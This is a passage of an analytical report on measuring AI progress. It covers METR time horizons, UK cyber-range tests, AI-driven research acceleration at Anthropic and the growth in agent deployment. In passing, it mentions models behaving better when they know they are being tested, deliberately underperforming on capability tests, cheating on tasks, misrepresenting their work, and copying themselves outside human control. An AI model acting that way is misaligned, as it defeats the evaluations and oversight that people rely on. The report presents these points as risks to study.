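Near the ceiling, a small difference in the success rate corresponds to a large difference in the horizon. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a test has 20 independent tasks that each take people ten hours, and β is 0.86. If a model completes 10 of them, its true success rate probably lies between 27 and 73 percent, which puts its horizon between 3 and 31 hours. If it completes 18, the true rate probably lies between 68 and 99 percent, which puts the horizon anywhere from 24 hours to more than 1,500. If it completes all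 20, the results set no upper limit on its horizon.

METR's real estimate also uses the shorter tasks, which helps but makes the estimate depend on the assumed shape of the curve. In March, METR (2026) recalculated the estimate for Opus 4.6 with every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes counted as a success. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results were strictly better. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and removing them made it steeper. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15 percent of the total, lowered the estimate to 7 hours and 11 minutes, largely because of a few machine-learning research problems.

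The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Its analysis suggests that 80 percent of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. The tasks with the longest listed times are probably listed as that long partly because someone overestimated them, which raises the horizons of the best models.

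In January, METR more than doubled the number of long tasks in its test set. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already calls the expanded set "nearly saturated". In May, when METR added the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A test can saturate faster than its makers can extend it. Running an evaluation also takes time, typically at least one to two weeks according to METR, and several prominent models from the spring had no published time horizon.

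### The harder tasks of November 2026

METR's November report added tasks that take people far longer and more open-ended ones. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. They usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation.

In March, Cotra had guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. The best result in November was much closer to her abandoned January median. She may have been right to revise it anyway, because she was guessing about tasks like the old ones and the new set may be harder for models at the same human length. Working back from 27 hours at 3.6 months per doubling gives about 5 hours for February, at the very bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. Either the new tasks are harder in this sense or the 12-hour estimate was too high,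 and the two sets of results alone can't settle which. (Cotra did not rely on that estimate alone. Agents had also built programs, such as a compiler, that would have taken a person weeks or months.)

The models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found improvement on hard-to-score tasks. METR chose these tasks because they matter for automating AI research, which requires deciding which questions are worth asking. Companies can most easily train models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so a time horizon based on those tasks probably overstates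 what models can do on others.

In the 2025 data, models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those in a changing environment or with limited resources, but improved on them at a similar rate. METR later found similar exponential trends outside software, though at very different levels.

### Can the trend be right if the horizons are wrong?

Witkin makes the most sweeping criticism in *Against the METR graph*. He points out that the human times for the original test's main set of tasks come from about three successful attempts per task, by people recruited largely through METR employees' professional contacts. METR paid them by the hour, so they could earn more by working slowly, although it also offered bonuses for speed. They also lacked the background knowledge of people who do such work every day. When METR timed some repairs to its own software, the engineers who maintained the code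 were 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors.

If all the human times are five times too long, so are all the horizons. Correcting the error moves every model down by the same distance on a logarithmic scale and leaves the doubling time unchanged. Similarly, an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models together, which is why Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the trend than in any single horizon.

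Witkin replies that the errors may vary with task length, because expertise may save more time on long tasks. Suppose experts are 5 times as fast as METR's contractors on one-hour tasks and 18 times as fast on 27-hour ones. A rise from 1 hour to 27 would then become one from 12 minutes to 90, which is 2.9 doublings instead of 4.8. The doubling time would increase from 3.6 months to almost 6, a substantial correction, but growth would still be exponential.

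*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, examined how uncertainty in the human completion times affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, the long tasks look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time is shorter than METR's estimate.

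The doubling time is fairly solid, but the level is uncertain, which makes early warning harder because lead time depends on both. An uncertainty of a factor of 2.3 in the level equals 1.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the date on which models reach a given horizon could be off by more than four months either way, even if everyone agrees on the growth rate.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether each doubling of the time horizon represents the same gain in ability. They estimated how hard each task was for AI models and found that difficulty barely increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed most of this easier range between GPT-4, which had a horizon of under 4 minutes, and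 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had one of about an hour. Some of the rapid growth in that period may reflect the tasks more than the models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend itself, and difficulty rises almost steadily with task length above 30 minutes, where the leading models are now.

### Ramez Naam's data from inside the companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares the test with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. He estimates METR-style horizons for the same models from an index of other benchmarks. At 80 percent success, these are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading model in September, he extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, implying internal horizons of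 about 12 and 9 minutes.

Part of the larger gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's own November result was up to 27 hours at 50 percent success. If the usual fivefold difference between the 50 and 80 percent time horizons holds, the 80 percent figure would be about 5 hours, which is 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes instead of 133 times.

Some of the remaining gap may come from whose completion times set the task lengths. If the companies used times for employees who know the code, the 5- to 18-fold difference that METR found between maintainers and contractors would account for much of the gap. Naam also discusses the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible for any model. If 15 percent are impossible, a model has to complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. With a β of 0.86, this requirement alone shortens the measured 80 percent horizon about fivefold.

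None of this shows that a 27-hour horizon means a model can take over three days of an engineer's ordinary work. METR itself rejects that reading because its tasks, unlike most jobs, are self-contained and clearly specified. Naam and METR agree on this more than his title suggests.

Naam's claim about growth matters more for lead time. A constant gap between the test and real work would only delay a given capability, whereas a widening gap would mean that the horizon on real work doubles more slowly. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. This is weak evidence so far, because four months is little more than one doubling at METR's rate and the tasks employees give a model can change as it improves. Another year of such data would be more informative than further argument about how long the tasks take humans.

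### What a longer horizon says about danger

A longer horizon is evidence that a model can complete longer technical tasks without help, an ability that some serious harms would require. Kwa and colleagues mention weapons development and AI systems that copy themselves outside human control. Nobody has established how long a horizon either would require, so D in the lead-time formula is unknown. The horizon is therefore more a vulnerability indicator, like the credit-to-GDP gap, than a measure of the time remaining.

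The relevant success rate also depends on the harm. Someone who can easily try again after each failure may need only a 20 percent chance of success, and the horizon at 20 percent is about five times as long as at 50 percent. But retrying helps less than this suggests, because models fail some tasks every time. If one mistake would expose the plan, the much shorter horizon at 80 percent or above is the better guide.

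The time horizon also doesn't measure what a model is inclined to do or whether safeguards would stop it. METR treats inclination separately, and notes that models typically know when they are being tested and behave better as a result. It says capable models may also deliberately underperform on capability tests. If they do, low scores are less reassuring than they look, though high scores would still be hard to dismiss.

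Cotra suspects that the measure may stop making sense beyond a few weeks of work. An hour of debugging is hard to divide among several people, but people routinely split up projects that take months. An agent that can reliably complete 80-hour tasks might complete much larger projects by dividing them among copies of itself. She doubts this would fully work, but if it often did, the number of hours would understate what a group of agents can do.

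### The UK's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended range. AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for the hardest one, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) adds the times and costs.

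| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No success | No success |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start, so the result does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. These limitations matter less for the comparison between models, since the older one failed every time.

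The range took five months to design, build and secure, and two models beat it the first time AISI tested them. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." If capability in this field doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's horizons do, it grows 2.6-fold in those five months. At that rate, a builder who wants a new test to last another year after it is finished has to aim for about 26 times the capability models have when work begins.

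For METR, starting from 27 hours, that would mean tasks of about 700 hours, or more than four months of full-time work. At the $50 to $100 an hour that Witkin says METR paid, one human attempt would cost $35,000 to $70,000 and might fail. The best models' time horizons would also have doubled before the attempt ended.

### Steady progress behind a pass-or-fail score

The change from no successes to a perfect record may have been a sudden jump, but a pass-or-fail score can also make steady improvement look like one. Suppose completing a network takes 30 steps in a row, each with the same chance of failure, and any failure ends the attempt. In the table, the chance of failure at each step halves from one row to the next.

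| Chance of failing each step | Average steps completed | Attempts that succeed | At least one success in 10 attempts | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.1% | 1% | 808 |
| 10% | 9 | 4% | 35% | 24 |
| 5% | 15 | 21% | 91% | 4.7 |
| 2.5% | 21 | 47% | 99.8% | 2.1 |
| 1.25% | 25 | 69% | Nearly 100% | 1.5 |

An evaluator who tested each model once would probably record failures in the first three or four rows and a success in the last. One who counted steps would see progress from the start, because the average number of steps more than doubles between the first row and the second while the success rate stays below 5 percent.

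AI researchers had a version of this dispute in 2022 and 2023. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models scored close to chance and models above a certain size did much better. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from how the answers were scored. If a five-digit arithmetic answer counts only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right 50 percent of the time scores 3 percent, and one that gets each digit right 90 percent of the time scores 59 percent. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit, much of the apparent jump became a gradual rise.

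Their argument explains why a jump can be predictable in principle, but the jump can still be harmful. A user wants the whole sum to be right, and an attacker who completes 29 steps out of 30 may have gained nothing. Evaluators who want early warning should read the finer measure, which moves sooner, alongside the pass rate, which is often closer to the harm.

Parts of METR's test have the same weakness. Some of its research tasks produce a continuous score, which METR converts to a pass or fail by comparing it with human performance. Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at one of these tasks, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, passed every attempt. A small improvement, from just below the human standard to just above it, would produce that result.

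The simplest improvement is to make many attempts, which can reveal a success rate of a few percent that one or two attempts would miss. Even so, a model that fails 12 times out of 12 could have a true success rate as high as about 22 percent. In the 30-step example, halving the failure rate at each step twice would raise that rate to almost 70 percent.

Cost per success can't be measured until the first success, so it gives a first sign later than counting steps does. But it keeps changing even when all attempts succeed. Both Astra models succeeded on every attempt at AISI's range, but the newer one cost about 60 percent less per success. This measure helps show how many people could afford an attack, which the pass rate can no longer do.

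Counting steps works best when the evaluators built the route into the range themselves and know its steps. Without a built-in route, models may take different paths, and two models that have each reached half of the machines may not be equally close to the goal. AISI made its hardest range more realistic by leaving the route open, but this also made partial progress harder to score.

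## Automation of AI research inside the companies

Tests such as METR's measure what a finished model can do. How soon a better one follows depends partly on who does the work, and staff at AI companies now hand most of their coding and some of their research to the models they are trying to improve. If better models speed up the research that produces their successors, the doubling time may shrink, and the original lead-time formula would then overstate the time left. The companies hold the best evidence on whether this is happening, and outsiders see only part of it.

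### The feedback loop

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, since designing machines is one of those activities. The better machine could then design one better still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

The modern version concentrates on software, because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, while better chips take years to design and manufacture. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, the chips of one leading developer could support the equivalent of at least millions of them. Such companies now employ thousands. (The group includes OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic,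 the maker of the Claude models, as well as academics with no such stake.)

A larger workforce may not speed up progress, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first, leaving harder ones for later. Chan and colleagues weigh these two effects using the returns to research effort, or r. In its simplest form, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles.

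Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and total research effort has just doubled. Software is now 2^r times as efficient as before, so the same chips can run 2^r times as many AI researchers. The next doubling of total effort takes twice as much work as the last one, so it lasts 2/2^r = 2^(1−r) times as long.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for all later doublings, in lengths of the next one |
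|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | No limit |
| 1 | The same | No limit |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 7.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 3.4 |
| 1.9 | 0.54 times | 2.2 |

Progress slows if r is below one, continues at the same rate if r is one, and accelerates if r is above one. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

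### Lead time when growth accelerates

Most of the tenfold increase over 18 months would come near the end. In this model, every 1 percent gain in software efficiency raises the speed of progress, x, by a fixed fraction of a percent. Those gains arrive at speed x, so the percentage growth rate of x is proportional to x. This means x increases by a·x² per unit of time, where a is a constant, rather than by a·x as in exponential growth. Each doubling of x therefore takes half as long as the one before.

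Under this rule 1/x falls steadily, by a per unit of time, and reaches zero after 1/(a·x). That is the time left before x grows without limit. The lead time between a visible level V and a level D at which action fails is the difference between two such times:

lead time = (1/a) × (1/V − 1/D)

If progress becomes ten times as fast over 18 months, with each doubling in speed taking half as long as the one before, the first doubling takes 10 months, the second 5 and the third 2.5. The last step, from eight times the original speed to ten, takes two weeks. The table assumes that oversight fails at ten times the original speed, but that limit is invented.

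| Speed when someone notices | Lead time if growth accelerates | Lead time if speed keeps doubling every 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 14 months | 30 months |
| 2 times | 8 months | 23 months |
| 4 times | 3 months | 13 months |
| 8 times | 2 weeks | 3 months |

If a regulator needs nine months to respond and starts when the speed has doubled, the response comes a month late. With a steady doubling time, the regulator would have had 14 months to spare.

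The formula implies that all remaining growth takes no longer than the last doubling did. Raising D therefore adds very little time. Institutions that could cope with 100 times the original speed instead of 10 times would gain less than two months, compared with 33 months under steady exponential growth. Earlier detection keeps much more of its benefit. Noticing the acceleration at 1.25 times the original speed instead of twice adds six months, almost as much as it would if the doubling time were constant.

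### Generation time

Taken literally, the a·x² rule makes progress infinitely fast on a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that this result comes partly from the equations economists choose. Economists usually make an AI system's rate of improvement proportional to a power of its capability, A. (Ord also calls this exponent r, but it is not the returns to research effort.) With such equations, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity.

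If A instead grows at a rate of A × log(A), it outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date. Its percentage growth rate doubles only when A is squared, for example from 100 to 10,000, whereas under the a·x² rule that rate doubles whenever x doubles.

Ord's more practical argument concerns the generation time, which here is how long AI developers take to complete one round of improving a system and putting it to work on the next round. If every round takes at least three months, at most four fit into a year, and capability is finite after four rounds no matter how much each adds. A singularity requires the length of a round to shrink towards zero. Ord expects that any period of faster-than-exponential growth would probably end once developers could no longer shorten the rounds.

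This makes the most extreme curves less likely, but it doesn't guarantee much time to respond. If each round takes three months, a nine-month response would still span three rounds, and each could bring a large improvement. Ord's argument is also a good reason to track generation time directly. If a company cut its rounds to one month and each still brought the same percentage gain, growth would be three times as fast before any single model looked unusually impressive.

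According to Chan and colleagues, large training runs can take three months or more. But companies can keep improving a model after its main training run, so the effective time between generations may already be shorter.

### Reasons to doubt an explosion

Chip design already has a feedback loop of this kind, since better chips run better design software, but it has not led to an explosion. Chan and colleagues argue that AI could be different because it could replace people in a much larger share of the work, so that each advance speeds up more of the research behind the next. They accept that four frictions could still prevent an explosion.

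The value of r already accounts for diminishing returns, but its estimates come from limited data and a simplified model. If the true value is 1.2, a small drop would be enough to stop progress from accelerating. It may well drop, since the estimates rely on historical data and new ideas could become harder to find more quickly than they did in the past.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Limited evidence suggests that software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it isn't known whether they do. Some small experiments poorly predict what works at full scale, though researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones. Training data may run short too. After 2028, the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress. Models can generate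 their own practice material in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but progress in biology may have to wait for laboratory results.

Some tasks may be hard to automate. If AI did 90 percent of research instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only ten times as fast. A hundredfold speedup would require automating 99 percent. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which sufficiently fast automation overcomes this problem, but they say there are no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate. The last friction is that some processes, such as training runs, take months however many researchers there are.

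Any one of these limits would prevent an explosion if it were tight enough. Current models also have obvious weaknesses as researchers. They sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced staff can solve. Chan and colleagues themselves say productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, although they think newer systems are probably approaching it.

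But most of the frictions limit how fast progress eventually gets, and even a more modest acceleration could leave little time to act. In the 18-month example, progress goes from two to five times its original speed in six months. Regulators could still be too late even if progress never accelerated further and the sceptics were right that there would be no explosion.

### From 1 to 26 percent

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides the most direct public measurement of the loop. The company estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026. Chan and colleagues describe this as work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, and put the share in March at 1 percent.

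A logistic curve is a natural way to extrapolate a share, because a share can't exceed 100 percent. The odds rose from 1:99 in March to 26:74 in August, a 35-fold increase. That is 5.1 doublings in five months, or about one a month. At that rate, reaching even odds takes another 1.5 doublings, or about six weeks. The table compares this curve with two others that fit the same two readings, each dated to the middle of its month.

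| Curve through both readings | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Mid-September 2026 | Mid-October 2026 |
| Logistic | End of September 2026 | Early January 2027 |
| Straight line | Early January 2027 | Early September 2027 |

All three curves pass exactly through the two readings, so the data don't favor any of them. The logistic curve illustrates how quickly a share can change, but there are good reasons not to use it as a forecast. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, which may be too high or based on a different standard from one version to the next. Companies also automate the easiest tasks first, so getting from 26 to 50 percent may be harder than getting from 1 to 26. And if AI makes some kinds of experiment easier to run, staff will order more of them, and AI's share of the work will rise even if people do as much as before.

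Forecasters who used Anthropic's more detailed data got later dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of the year. One more reading, in early December 2026, would help to choose between these forecasts, because the logistic curve implies a share of about 83 percent by then and the straight line implies 44 percent.

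Even if Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly, the company's research would go only about 1.35 times as fast if Claude gave no help with the rest.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the report in May and concluded that it did not adequately support this claim. METR objected that Anthropic's staff survey had a small sample and coarse answer options, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR agreed that the risk from these models was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests. It asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators.

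Anthropic's next risk report came out in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

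The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company crosses it when capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its early-warning threshold, though it agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR published this judgment on 5 November, 113 days later, slightly longer than its own estimate of the doubling time for AI time horizons.

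METR published a broader assessment the same day. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

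The main published evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

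METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed important evidence it could not discuss, and noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The published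 index supports the claim that progress has accelerated, but the public has to rely largely on METR's judgment for the claim that AI is the main cause.

Outsiders also couldn't see the acceleration until late. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The scores of unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. In the lead-time formula, V is lower for people inside the company than for everyone else.

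### What a doubled pace implies

Cotra points out that a simple extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. The a·x² rule gives a similar period. If the speed of progress doubled in the year to October 2026, all remaining progress would take at most another year, and the next doubling would take only six months. Progress would be about four times as fast as the old rate by April 2027, which evaluators could check. METR's estimate is an average for the whole year since October 2025, so it can't by itself show whether progress is still accelerating or jumped once to a higher speed.

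Some forecasters have already changed their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (On a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November was below 4 percent in even their most aggressive model. They now think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. METR's report was their biggest single reason, so their forecast doesn't independently support the report.

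If AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have more than doubled the effective amount of research labour. Capability depends on training compute as well as software, so software progress has to speed up by perhaps two to three times to double the total. Software progress depends on both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays fixed, doubling the pace of software progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra roughly estimates that labour must increase tenfold. Anthropic's staff have informally reported an increase of about twelvefold.

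The same arithmetic supports the sceptics, because each further doubling of software progress would take another fourfold increase in labour, even if new ideas did not become harder to find. The agreement between 10 and 12 is not strong evidence, because people judge their own productivity poorly. Respondents to an earlier survey by METR (2026) believed that AI tools made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt even those figures.

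Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold productivity gain strictly. The company would have to be indifferent between having its AI and having staff who did everything, including thinking and attending meetings, four times as fast without it. In April, the article called a gain that large very unlikely, but according to its title, a real one would lead to a radical change of view.

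The amount of code is easier to measure but harder to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this figure that, if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

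A controlled trial would be more reliable, and METR began one in August 2025. METR (2026) reported that the results had become unreliable, mainly because more and more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who still volunteered were probably the ones AI helped least, so the trial would underestimate the gain. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour also changed who volunteered.

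### Early and late indicators

Chan and colleagues want companies to report standard measurements to governments and independent auditors. Some of these would change before research speeds up much, and others only afterwards. The table lists these measurements and others that companies and evaluators already use.

| Indicator | Public figure | Timing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a round of improvement | Three months or more for some large training runs | Early | Companies also improve models between large runs |
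| Model's choice of next research step matches a researcher's judgment | 64% at Anthropic, April 2026 | Early | Covers only selected difficult moments |
| Share of research led by AI | 26% at Anthropic, August 2026 | Early | The company's models do the rating |
| Spending on staff, experiments and AI labour | Incomplete | Early | Needs a model to convert it into r |
| Share of code written by AI | Over 80% at Anthropic, May 2026 | Early, now close to its ceiling | Coding is only part of research |
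| Growth of capability scores | 1.9 times the earlier rate at Anthropic | Late | Averages many months |
| Incidents involving internal AI systems | Incomplete | Late | Harm may already have begun |

The share of code written by AI shows how an early indicator can lose its value. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025, and it led about 1 percent of research 14 months later. Anyone who took the code figure seriously could have had more than a year's notice of the change in research. Now that AI writes most of the code, further increases in its share can provide little evidence about whether research is still accelerating.

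Claude has more room to improve at choosing the next step in research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched researchers' judgment at difficult points in 51 percent of cases in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Research consists largely of such decisions, and making them is likely to be among the hardest skills to automate.

Pretraining loss could also give a fairly early sign. It measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, which may be months before the public sees the finished product. OpenAI published its loss curve in November 2026, and in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) see remarkable acceleration in it over the past year or so. This supports METR's finding with a different measurement from another company. But loss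 misses improvements from later training, and developers can manipulate it. For example, Larsen and colleagues describe a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was.

Training compute now looks less reliable as an early indicator than it once did, even though companies have to obtain chips and electricity before they can train a model. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high.

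As algorithms become more efficient, models are more capable by the time they reach a trigger set at a fixed amount of compute. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only a ninth of that in two years, and a trigger at 10^26 would miss it. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) worries that this undermines international agreements that would monitor only the largest computing clusters. A commenter points out that Kaplan's figure covers most of the models, so the strongest ones may still have used more compute.

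Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company needs it to run experiments, to run AI systems that do research, and to train the final model. How a company divides its chips among these uses may therefore be a better early indicator than the size of any single training run. People inside the company would see a larger share of chips going to AI systems that do research before those systems' work produced a stronger model. Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how it allocates its compute.

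## The spread of AI agents into use

The number of AI agents in use can keep growing even if the models behind them stop improving. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and anyone with enough chips can run more copies of it. Capability tests are therefore little help in tracking how many agents are in use.

The signs of deployment tend to appear in sequence because each step makes the next possible. Companies install chips, people sign up for agents and start using them, the agents' work adds to what firms produce, and firms then change how many people they hire. The later signs are closer to what most people worry about, but they have more possible causes.

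### Installed capacity

The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, an Epoch AI analysis of all AI chips sold to date. The raw computing power of those chips grew only 2.6-fold. The higher figure comes from an index, introduced in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), that also counts memory and the links between chips. Memory is often the bottleneck because a model has to read its parameters from memory for each small piece of output.

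| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Computing power of all chips sold, year to mid-2026 | 2.6-fold | 8.7 months |
| Total computing power, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Capacity to run agents, year to mid-2026 | 4.6-fold | 5.5 months |

The quarterly sales figure comes from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, and the figure for growth since 2022 comes from Epoch AI's data on chip production. Epoch AI expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow. But none of these figures accounts for models that need less computing to do the same work. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology.

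Hardware supply gives earlier notice than any other deployment measure, because manufacturers have to make the parts before anyone can run more agents. The supply of high-bandwidth memory currently limits how many AI chips manufacturers can produce. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected memory shipments through 2027 to estimate that the next two years' chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents with today's most capable models, or billions with cheaper ones. Delays in building data centres could postpone this.

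These numbers are an upper limit on deployment, and actual use may be lower. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found in May that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, was growing much faster than supply. While that lasts, new chips will probably be busy soon after they are switched on. If demand weakened, growth in capacity could become a false alarm, because use might not grow with it.

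### Accounts and daily use

On 8 September 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced a personal agent that can shop for its users and work with their email and calendars. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is just under 3 percent of the two countries' population.

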